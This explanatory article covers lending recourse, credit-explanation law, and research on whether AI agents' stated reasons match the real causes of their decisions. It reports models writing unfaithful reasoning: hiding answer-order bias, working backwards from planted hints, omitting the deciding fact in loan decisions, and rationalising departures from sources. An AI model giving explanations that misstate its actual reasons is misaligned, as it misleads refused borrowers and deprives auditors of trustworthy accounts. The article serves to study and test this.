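Gaming also undermines the advice. Suppose 200 applicants a year barely pass the lender's test, and 5% of them default. The lender then tells refused applicants how to raise their scores, and 100 people with a 20% risk of default follow the advice and pass without lowering that risk. There are now 30 defaults among 300 borrowers, or 10%. If the lender tolerates no more than 8%, it has to tighten the test. People still following the old advice will fail, and so may some of the original 200, who did nothing wrong.

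*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies this feedback and finds that advice can become invalid after the model is retrained if the advice depends on, or changes, features that don't cause the outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) designs the credit model and the advice together, so that the model accounts for how people will respond, and reports better predictions and less incentive to game the model. Records of past loans don't show how refused applicants would have responded to advice they never received, so a test on those records has to assume a response.

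Models also change for reasons unrelated to the advice, such as a recession or a new owner. A lender can allow for this by recommending an action that would succeed under a range of future rules. If the advice must still work after a 5% rise in the pass mark, to 236,250, the applicant's salary target becomes $89,500 instead of $85,000. The applicant would then have to earn an extra $4,500 to guard against a change that may never happen. The lender could also promise to apply the old rule to anyone who follows its advice within a year, which moves the risk of a rule change from the borrower to the lender.

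### What the law requires

Neither American nor European law requires a lender to tell a refused borrower which actions would lead to approval, let alone which would improve repayment. The rules concern the decision and the data behind it, so a lender can comply without a causal model of the borrower.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender sends these in an adverse action notice or tells the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But under the rule's official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

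The commentary accepts several ways to pick the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If those people have an average salary of $80,000 and an average balance of $29,000, the applicant in the example is 5,000 points behind on salary and 20,000 behind on balance, so the balance is the main reason. This is a form of feature attribution, and lenders can also derive such reasons from Shapley values. The law requires the reasons to be ones that counted in the lender's decision, which is something like asking for the decision cause, but the lender need not mention in the notice that $30,000 would have been enough.

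The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, explained what this meant for AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which said that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. A 2023 circular added that they can't tick the closest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation but left the Act and Regulation B in place. NCLC (2025), an American consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

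The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims this would reveal trade secrets must submit the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

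The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Such an explanation concerns changes to the data, so a lender could provide one by saying that the application would have passed with a balance of $30,000, without working out what effect a raise would have.

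The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it may not apply when a lender's staff genuinely review an agent's proposals. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says they were still being negotiated in summer 2026.

Article 86 of the European Union's *AI Act* adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that these include assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, but it doesn't mention causes or advice.

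It is unclear when borrowers can start to rely on Article 86. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right formally exists already. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are in use before the postponed requirements begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A borrower whom an existing system refuses in late 2026 therefore has a weak claim under Article 86 and would do better to rely on the GDPR.

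## Are an agent's stated reasons the causes of its decision?

An agent's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its decision. The airline agent said it sold because of the pay talks and the chart, but it sold because of the risk tool's false warning. Most agents built on language models already produce some explanation with each decision, and it usually sounds sensible. A lender that let its agent write the reasons it owes a refused borrower could therefore give the wrong ones.

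The claim that an agent's stated reasons caused its decision can mean two things. It can mean that the facts in the explanation led to the decision, which is what makes an explanation faithful. It can also mean that writing the explanation led to the decision, so that different words would have led to a different trade. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word can depend only on what comes before it. If an agent sends a sell order and then writes "I sold because of the warning", the sentence has no effect on the sale, but it is still true if the warning led to the sale.

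The text a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer. Many researchers have tested whether it does so in the way it appears to.

### Four ways to connect the reasoning and the answer

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use two interventions. One replaces the model's reasoning with random reasoning and leaves the question alone. The other adds a misleading hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is 12", and leaves the reasoning alone. The results place a model in one of four causal structures for each task:

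| Structure | Does random reasoning change the answer? | Does the hint change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

In a causal chain, the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. Under a common cause, the model reaches its answer in some way it does not state, and the reasoning only justifies that answer. Full connection is a mixture of the two. Fu and colleagues interpret isolation to mean that the model memorised the answer.

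They measure each effect as a share of the largest fall in accuracy that was possible:

relative effect = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / largest possible fall

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 multiplies three-digit numbers with 99.0% accuracy. Random reasoning lowers this to 65.2%, a relative drop of 34.1%. The hint lowers it only to 98.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, so this is a causal chain. When GPT-4 adds nine-digit numbers, random reasoning lowers accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but the hint lowers it to 82.6%, which indicates a common cause.

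Fu and colleagues gave six tasks to each of five ordinary language models and five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The causal chain fitted 30% of the results for ordinary models and 63% for reasoning models. Replacing the reasoning had no significant effect in 47% of cases for ordinary models and about 7% for reasoning models.

Training seems to matter more than the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, trained with rewards for answers that a program could check, showed the causal chain on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 showed it on three, the same number as an ordinary Qwen model.

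The measured effects are weaker than the label "causal chain" suggests. On a set of 600 logic questions, replacing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with random reasoning lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 74.0%. This counts as a causal chain, although the model still answered most questions correctly without its own reasoning. GPT-4 had a relative effect of 7.1% on another logic test, only slightly smaller than DeepSeek-R1's 8.3%, but that test had 204 questions and the effect was not significant. Random reasoning is also unlike anything the model would write, so the unfamiliar text itself may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

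The hint test is also limited, because it holds the reasoning fixed and so detects only the hint's direct effect on the answer. It would miss a hint that led to a wrong answer by distorting the reasoning. The test of DeepSeek-R1's long "thinking" stage, which comes before a tidier set of steps, has the same limitation. Randomising the thinking had almost no effect on the answers, but the later steps were held fixed, and the thinking may have affected the answers by shaping those steps.

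An explanation can be faithful even if it and the decision have a common cause. For example, a risk tool's warning could trigger a sale and, separately, lead the agent to write that it sold because of the warning. That explanation would correctly identify the cause of the sale, even if rewriting it wouldn't change the decision to sell.

### Changing an input and reading the explanation

The other standard test is to change a fact in the prompt, then check whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning mentions that fact. Researchers often plant the fact themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the options in multiple-choice questions were reordered, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option that the new order favoured. When that option was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it and never mentioned the order. In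 another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Measurements inside the model indicated that it worked backwards from the hint and produced the intermediate value 0.8 because it led to 4.

Reasoning models do better than ordinary ones on such tests, but their stated reasons are still not reliable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that when reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

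Tests with planted hints are a poor guide to lending, because loan applications don't contain the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies the test to ordinary facts in three kinds of decision, including whether to approve each of 2,500 synthetic loan applications. It reports an "unverbalized bias" when a fact changes the decisions by more than chance can explain and the model's reasoning rarely mentions that fact in the cases where the decision changed.

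Suppose an investigator writes 1,000 applications in two versions that differ only in whether the applicant rents or owns a home. The agent reaches different decisions in 60 pairs, refusing only the renter in 45 and only the owner in 15. If home ownership made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 such tests. That is rare enough to be evidence of an effect even if the investigator tested 100 different facts. If the agent's stated reasons mention home ownership in only 4 of the 120 decisions in those pairs, the agent has a bias that a reader of those reasons would almost certainly miss.

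The test catches omissions, but an agent could pass it by listing every input each time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a reverse test that catches this. The investigator writes a new prompt that changes the factors the reasoning called decisive, then checks whether the decision changes accordingly. If an agent attributes a refusal to low income but still refuses the same applicant with a high income, the explanation has failed, unless the applicant also had a default that was enough for a refusal by itself.

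### What newer models leave out

Recent work finds gaps in models' stated reasoning even without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can answer "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?", and give reasoning to support each answer. Its own experiments with counterfactual prompts also produced reasoning that contained no false cause but omitted an important part of the decision. A reader could not have predicted from that reasoning what the model would do.

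An explanation can also disclose what the model did and still mislead. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests whether models follow an instruction to stay faithful to a source. With opposing sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure and departing from its content without comment. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81.3%. Claude's reasoning looks responsible to anyone who hasn't seen the instruction. If a financial agent is told to value a company from its filings alone, an auditor therefore needs that instruction as well as the agent's reasons.

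Users often cannot see the raw reasoning of the newest commercial models, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) studies Astra among other models and finds that Astra resolves elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. The evidence is indirect, since the text it analyses may differ from Astra's hidden reasoning. If the finding is right, a step's absence from the text is only weak evidence that the model skipped it. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) produced loan decisions whose written reasoning omitted the deciding fact.

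*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between faithfulness and whether the answer is correct. A profitable trade is therefore no evidence that the agent made it for the reasons it wrote down. The paper does find that the answer step becomes less faithful as the model becomes less certain of its answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. An agent's explanation of a close decision therefore deserves more suspicion than its explanation of an easy one.

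### Self-explanations in credit

Financial studies have mostly compared explanations with attribution scores instead of testing them by intervention. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small language models 21 facts about each of a set of past loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and asked for the probability of repayment. The models had no training on the task. The best, Gemma-2-9B, had an AUROC of 0.67 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.73 for LightGBM, a conventional model built from decision trees.

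The researchers then calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. Separately, they asked each language model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against repayment. The SHAP values agreed for two of them, but Gemma's were positive at high debt ratios, as though more debt made repayment more likely. The answers and the SHAP values agreed for all three models on the loan's sub-grade, which is LendingClub's detailed risk rating.

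This is a useful warning about Gemma but weak evidence about explanations of individual decisions. The question about each feature concerned lending in general, so a model could answer it from textbook knowledge without any access to how it scores loans. The models also wrote a short explanation for each loan, but the prompt put the probability first, so the explanation could not have caused it. AlMarri and colleagues report the detailed comparison only for the general answers on two features.

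The SHAP values have problems too. Calculating them involves mixing values from different loans, which can create an impossible loan with grade A and sub-grade G5. A sub-grade already contains the grade, so a loan with sub-grade B3 must have grade B.

Agreement with Shapley values doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The two can agree because both reflect common beliefs about credit. A matching explanation can also be wrong about what would have changed the decision, because Shapley values don't distinguish joint causes, which were all needed for the decision, from overdetermination, where any one cause would have been enough.

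A mismatch between the agent's stated reason and the top-ranked feature is also weak evidence that the reason is wrong. For the airline sale, the calm market had a larger Shapley value than the warning. If the agent had written that it sold because of the warning, the explanation would have been right, but a comparison with the top-ranked feature would have counted it as wrong.

### Language models that explain another model's decision

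A lending agent often gets its decision from a separate credit model and only writes the explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 24 facts about each LendingClub loan and two credit models. The models were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and XGBoost, the tree-based method from the earlier simulations.

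When the researchers gave the language models a ranking of the features, the models made only one error in 3,000 attempts to copy it. Claude changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months", which would be a serious mistake in a letter to a borrower.

The researchers then withheld the ranking and asked for the four most important features. The language models saw the loan's details, the credit model's predicted probability of default and the actual outcome. The table gives the average share of the correct four features that each one named, with no examples in the prompt and then with two worked examples:

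| Language model | Logistic, none | Logistic, two | XGBoost, none | XGBoost, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would give an average of 4/24, or 0.167. Without examples, two of the three language models did worse than that on the logistic regression, presumably because they named features that usually matter in lending while the regression relied on others. The examples helped more with the logistic regression, perhaps because the same features tend to rank highly for every borrower, so a language model can partly copy its answer from the examples.

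These results are unsurprising, because the language models couldn't see how the credit models worked and had to guess. An agent that writes refusal letters from only the application and the decision would also be guessing. Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should put an existing ranking into words and leave the ranking to formal attribution methods, though even an accurate wording would repeat any errors in the ranking. American lenders have a legal motive to follow this advice, since a refusal notice must give the real reasons.

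### What trading agents cite

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) collected reasons from trading agents based on 21 language models, which ran in live markets for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each day the agents received prices, news and their own recent holdings, and divided a simulated portfolio among 15 American stocks and cash. They did the same with contracts on Polymarket.

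Another language model then read each explanation and recorded whether it referred to news, past prices or the agent's existing position. News came up most often in both markets, followed by past prices. The agents cited news more often on Polymarket and past prices more often in stocks. Many explanations cited more than one source, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

These counts measure what agents write about. Suppose an agent cites news on 45 of the 50 days and its existing position on 10, but withholding the news would have changed its trades on only 5 days, while withholding the position would have changed them on 30. The count would rank news far ahead of position, although position affected the trades six times as often. Finding out which source mattered requires removing each one and running the agent again.

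The prompt also includes a request for a brief explanation of why the allocation "improves return rate", which encourages the agent to justify its decision. The explanation comes before the allocation in the required format, so it could influence the trade, but nobody tested this by editing the explanations.

In one of the benchmark's case studies, the facts that agents cited don't show what caused their decision. On 17 October, after news that Ukraine's president had visited the White House, most agents increased their bets on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. They cited both the diplomatic news and a rise in the contract's price to 0.18. Either fact alone could have led them to trade, or they might have needed both. Yu, Li and You describe the reasoning as more grounded than it was four days earlier, when most agents reacted to two optimistic headlines and made no profit. The later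 bet did make a profit, but that doesn't show which of the cited facts led the agents to place it.

### Comparing stated reasons with behaviour

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, come closer to a direct test. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They then estimated from 400 other problems how much weight each model actually gave to each attribute:

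log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βₖ × (A's level − B's level on attribute k)

The levels count as −1, 0 and 1, and the attribute that adds most to the predicted choice is the inferred driver.

Suppose an agent picks between two companies using weights of 1.5 for low debt, 0.4 for growth and 1.0 for a low share price, with β₀ equal to zero. Company A is one level better on debt, two levels better on growth and one level worse on price. The log-odds are 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.3, so the agent picks A 79% of the time. Low debt is the main cause of this preference, although growth is the most visible difference and would be a natural explanation. Making the companies equal on debt reduces A's chance of being picked to 45%, while making them equal on growth reduces it only to 62%.

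Across four model families, each tested with extended reasoning on and off, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute the model named matched the inferred driver in 61.0% of cases. On all three subjects, extended reasoning improved the match for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B but worsened it for Ministral-3-14B.

Some mismatches between the stated attribute and the inferred driver are harmless, because two attributes can matter almost equally. Mismatches occurred in 42.0% of cases where the top two contributions were closest and 11.0% where they were furthest apart. But across 314 mismatches, removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the stated attribute changed it in 36.0%.

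The stated reasons were informative, but in these disputed cases a simple formula fitted to past behaviour was the better guide. However, the formula can't represent joint causes because it adds up separate effects, and in about 40% of the disputed cases, removing the driver it identified left the decision unchanged. The choices were artificial and none was financial, although picking between loan applicants or shares has a similar form.

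### Why stated reasons are still worth having

Stated reasons require almost no extra computation because the model writes them in the same call as the decision. The SHAP values in the study by AlMarri and colleagues took about 440 model calls per loan, or 110,000 for 250 loans.

An agent's stated reasons can also be part of the calculation that produces its answer. Random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0%, but on school-level word problems only from 94.6% to 93.2%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, reports more widely that answers depend more on the written reasoning when a problem needs more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that it can become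 "performative" once the model has settled on an answer.

An agent's written steps are more likely to be a cause of its answer when it has to calculate what a borrower owes after several changes of interest rate. An investigator can test this by altering one figure in the steps and seeing whether the total changes with it. Selling a holding because a tool returned a warning needs hardly any computation, so the written reasons are less likely to be the cause of that decision.

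Even unreliable reasons help an investigator decide what to test. Nobody can try removing every combination of inputs, but the airline agent's explanation mentions only the headline and the chart. The investigator can replay the decision without the headline, without the chart, and without either, running each version several times because the model's output varies. If the agent still sells about as often in all three versions, the investigator can turn to the inputs the explanation left out, starting with those that arrived just before the order, such as the warning.

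## Which inputs changed the agent's decision?

The most direct way to test whether an input caused a decision is to change the input and replay the decision, which an investigator can do without seeing inside the model. The result is easy to misread, though, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, an edited input can contradict the other inputs, and the same fact can reach the agent by several routes.

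### Replaying the airline sale

The investigator first saves everything that reached the agent on the morning of the sale, including the headlines, the chart image, the retrieved note and the tools' replies, along with the model's version and settings. Inputs collected again later may differ from the originals. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, warns that a news database may record when it received a story instead of when the story came out, and that suppliers sometimes fill in company figures afterwards. A chart image drawn later can reveal prices from after the sale through its axes or notes.

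The next step is to rerun the frozen case without changing anything, which shows how much the decision varies by chance. Suppose the agent sells in 90 of 100 unchanged reruns. (If it sold in only two, the saved case would probably be missing something that mattered on the day.) The investigator then replaces one input with a realistic alternative, runs that version 100 times as well, and compares the rates of selling:

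| Version of the morning | Sales in 100 runs | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | |
| Routine headline instead of the pay talks | 87 | −3 points (−12 to +6) |
| Risk tool replies that the holding is within limits | 12 | −78 points (−87 to −69) |

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the interval is approximately

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √{ [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / n }

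The warning clearly helped cause the sale. The headline may have had no effect, or an effect of up to 12 points. With only ten runs of each version, even a drop from nine sales to six could be due to chance, because the interval would run from −66 to +6 points.

Replaying this morning also narrows the answer to the earlier counterfactual question. Average behaviour on calm mornings put the probability that the sale depended on the warning between 67% and 100%. In the replays, the agent sells 90% of the time with the warning and 12% of the time without it. Of every 90 sales made with the warning, between 78 and 88 must therefore depend on it, so the probability is between 87% and 98%, apart from sampling error.

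### What to put in an input's place

Deleting a headline removes its claim, but the agent may also treat the absence of news as information. Replacing it with a routine headline about the same company, with a similar length and source, is usually better. The replacement should also keep the same presentation, because *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that the presentation of a news item can matter more than its claim.

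Prices are harder to edit because the agent receives them in several forms. If the investigator removes the morning's $2 fall, the recent return, the moving averages, the gain on the holding and the candlestick chart all have to change too. Otherwise, the numbers show a steady price while the chart shows a fall. If the agent then holds, it may be reacting to this contradiction, which it would never meet in normal use. Marginal Shapley values have the same problem when they create impossible applicants.

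The investigator can test whether the chart adds anything to the numbers by removing only the image and keeping the prices. To test a stored memory, the investigator can replace it with another note that the search could have returned that morning, and to test a tool's reply, with a different valid reply in the usual format. Sending no reply instead tests how the agent copes with faults in message delivery.

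To measure a headline's total effect in a design like FinAgent, the investigator has to replace the headline before the agent summarises the news, then rerun every later step.

### Bad news and a falling price

Even a careful replacement can miss a cause when another input is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose an agent receives bad news about a company while its share price is falling, and the investigator runs all four combinations:

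| | Price falling | Price steady |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 98% sell | 96% sell |
| Routine news | 90% sell | 5% sell |

Replacing the bad news lowers the rate of selling by 8 points and replacing the price fall lowers it by 2, but replacing both lowers it by 93. The sale was overdetermined, meaning that either input was usually enough to cause it without the other, and we can see this only by replacing both.

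The interaction measures how far the two effects depend on each other:

interaction = (both) − (news only) − (price only) + (neither)

The interaction here is 98 − 96 − 90 + 5 = −83 points. A large negative value means that the inputs are redundant, so either one can produce the decision without the other. If the agent sold 98% of the time with both inputs and about 5% of the time with only one or neither, the interaction would be about +93 points, which would indicate a joint cause.

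Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three models on a larger grid of this kind. Each snapshot showed a holding of 300 shares in one of three companies. The share price had changed by one of nine amounts, from −6% to +6%, in the past five minutes. The agent had either just bought the shares or was already losing 3% on them, and it saw either no headline or a report that regulators were investigating the company. Each model answered each of the 108 snapshots three times.

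With the headline, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always selling the whole holding. Without it, Luna never traded, and DeepSeek mostly held but sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the holding was already losing money. In that state, removing the headline lowers DeepSeek's rate of selling only from 100% to 89%, and removing the price fall doesn't lower it at all, because the headline alone is enough to make it sell. This is the overdetermined pattern in a real model, although each of these rates comes from just nine answers, and eight sales in nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

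Averaging can also hide a cause that has opposite effects in different situations. After a price fall without a headline, Gemini bought more shares in up to 67% of cases if it had just bought the holding, but sold in up to 33% if the holding was losing money. In an average over both kinds of holding, these responses would partly cancel, and an investigator would underestimate how much the price mattered.

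Testing every combination of inputs is impractical for an agent with 20 inputs, but two simpler tests take only 40 comparisons in total. The first replaces each input in the real case, one at a time, to find the inputs that the decision needed, including those that mattered only in combination. The second starts from a neutral case and adds each input alone to find those that were enough by themselves. The two tests can still miss patterns that involve three or more inputs. *Seeing Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies models that make executive decisions for a company, uses the second test for images. Each model sees only the financial charts, only the growth charts or only the operational charts, and the researchers compare its decisions with those it makes from the full set.

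### When a summary changes the decision

Agents often act on a summary of a document, and the summary can change their decision even if every sentence in it is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 sections of large American companies' quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of their earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. Two language models judged whether the outlook for the share was good, bad or neutral, first from the full document and then from a summary about 4% as long.

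The researchers first measured random variation by having the models reread the unchanged documents. The judgement, averaged over three readings, changed for 7.0% of the reports and 5.7% of the calls. When the models read summaries by GPT-5.4 mini instead, it changed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls. The summaries therefore caused most of these changes.

One reason is that the summaries kept headline results but dropped the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context was 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back into the summaries that had changed a judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases for reports. Adding the same number of routine or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19% of cases, so almost any added text might have produced nearly half of the apparent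 recovery. The difference was less clear for calls, where the missing context restored the judgement in 33% of cases and the other facts did so in 19% to 27%. An investigator who edits an agent's inputs needs a similar control, such as a change to an irrelevant sentence.

The judgement also depended on which model wrote the summary. Summaries by any two of four models led to the same judgement for only about 75% of the documents. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to preserve caveats and comparisons lowered the rate of changed judgements to 21.2% for reports and 22.1% for calls, which is still at least three times the random variation. A changed judgement is one that differs from the judgement based on the full text, which may itself be wrong.

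If a financial agent works from summaries, removing a caveat from the original report may change nothing because the summary had already left it out. Replaying the final prompt can't reveal the omission either. The investigator has to replace the summary with the original text and see whether the agent still makes the same trade.

### Trading without the news

Replaying one decision shows what mattered in that case. To find out whether an agent generally benefits from an input, researchers remove or neutralise the input throughout a test, a method called ablation. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ablated news using the rta-bench-1 benchmark.

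The benchmark replays three periods of the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and a mostly rising market from January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives market conditions, its own portfolio and data on 56 large companies, with up to three recent headlines for each. It can hold up to ten stocks. Its orders fill at the next day's opening price, and it pays trading costs.

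The agent receives only headlines published before the day's close. To show why this cutoff matters, Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and bets on a fall after bad news. The rule made 0.32% per trade when it traded at the closing price on all of that day's headlines, including those published in the evening. It lost 0.07% per trade when it traded at the next open after publication.

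Six models from four companies completed 91 runs. None had a significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what a portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to certain styles of stock. Those exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The agents' individual trades did about as well as trades in randomly chosen stocks from the same sector on the same day.

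Wang then reconstructed the prompts to see which data were associated with purchases. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with good news. Software scored each stock's news from the wording of the headlines. When the score was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase was 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 3%. But the score had almost no correlation with the stock's return over the following week.

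This is still an observed association, so Wang also changed the news. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded the three periods with no news, and again with each company's news replaced by another company's, edited to carry the right name. With three runs per model and period, each change gave 18 runs to compare with matching runs that had the real news:

| Change | Difference in total return | Difference in five-day return per decision |
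|---|---|---|
| No news | −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 points (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another company's news | −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 points (−0.05 to +0.38) |

The agents cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions in the ordinary runs, yet removing the news or replacing it with another company's had no measurable effect on returns. Wang concludes that the agents earned as much without their headlines. That conclusion is less certain given the intervals, which include the possibility that real news could have raised returns by up to 3.4 points compared with no news, or 5.3 points compared with another company's news.

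Random variation explains why the intervals are wide. Two runs of the same model with the same settings and nearly the same code differed by 5.4 points on average. If such differences follow a bell curve, an average over 18 pairs has an interval of about ±3.1 points even if the news has no effect, which matches the interval in the first row of the table. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 180 pairs.

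### Different decisions, similar returns

An agent's return can stay the same even when many of its decisions change. If removing the news makes an agent buy one bank's stock instead of another's, and both stocks rise by 2%, the news changed the decision but not the return. Gains and losses from changed decisions can also cancel out. An unchanged return therefore doesn't show whether decisions changed, though a real change in returns does imply that some did, given the same prices and costs.

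Wang does not report how many decisions changed when the news was missing, but other results suggest that some did. Without news, Luna kept 13.9 percentage points more of its money in stocks, while Gemini kept 6.4 points less. The average change across both models was +3.8 points, with an interval that includes zero, but averaging may mask substantial effects in opposite directions.

Some of the apparent effect of headlines on selling seems to come from prices. When the agents could see the headlines, they sold 31.4% of holdings that had just had a bad headline and 20.3% of the others, a gap of 11.1 points. When the headlines were hidden, they still sold 31.2% and 23.7%, a gap of 7.5 points. Bad news often comes with a falling price, and the agents could see prices in both versions. When Wang compared matching runs, the headlines raised the rate of selling after bad news by only 1.3 points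 (−1.7 to +4.5).

In Wang and Saxena's grid, one bad headline led Luna to sell in 77% of cases and Gemini in 100%. That headline was a single serious report in a short prompt about one holding. In rta-bench-1, the bad news ranged from minor to serious and appeared alongside data on 55 other companies. Whether news causes these models to sell therefore depends on the case, and an average from one setting can't explain a particular sale in another.

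The effect also depends on which inputs the researcher counts as news. In a smaller experiment with nine stocks and funds, Wang removed Luna's headlines but left in the news score and warnings that the software had derived from them. Luna then kept 4.3 percentage points less of its money in stocks (−6.9 to −1.6), whereas it had kept more in stocks when all the news was removed in the main experiment. The comparison isn't exact because the experiments used different lists of stocks, but removing the headlines doesn't remove the information already derived from them.

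Counting the decisions that the news changed would require a different kind of replay, because once an agent makes one different trade, its portfolio and every later prompt differ too. The investigator would have to take each saved prompt from the ordinary runs and remove only the news. The 18 runs contain roughly 870 prompts, so replaying each one ten times with the news and ten times without it would take about 17,000 model calls.

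Instructions are inputs too, and one of them shows most clearly the difference between affecting decisions and affecting returns. Wang told Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when market conditions were uncertain or poor. The share of Luna's money in stocks fell by 30.3 points (interval 24.6 to 36.2), and it fell in all six pairs of runs, so the rule certainly changed what the agent did. The return changed by −5.6 points, but the interval was −19.4 to +4.5, so we can't tell from these runs whether the rule raised or lowered the return.

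Many ablations in finance report only returns. *StockBench* (2025) found that returns fell as news and then company fundamentals were removed, and concluded that agents combine text and numbers effectively. *F²Agent* (2026) also judges combinations of inputs by how well the agent trades. If such differences persist over enough runs, they show that the inputs were useful. But *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* points out that removing a whole feed doesn't show whether the model combined it intelligently with the other inputs, since a simpler rule might have captured the same value.

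### What the model remembers from training

An agent's decision may also depend on something no list of its inputs would show: its language model's training data may have covered the events it is now trading. An investigator can't simply replace this knowledge, as they could the notes in the agent's memory module. Wang asked Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.80) with the real movements, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training data end, the correlation was 0.25 and could have been zero.

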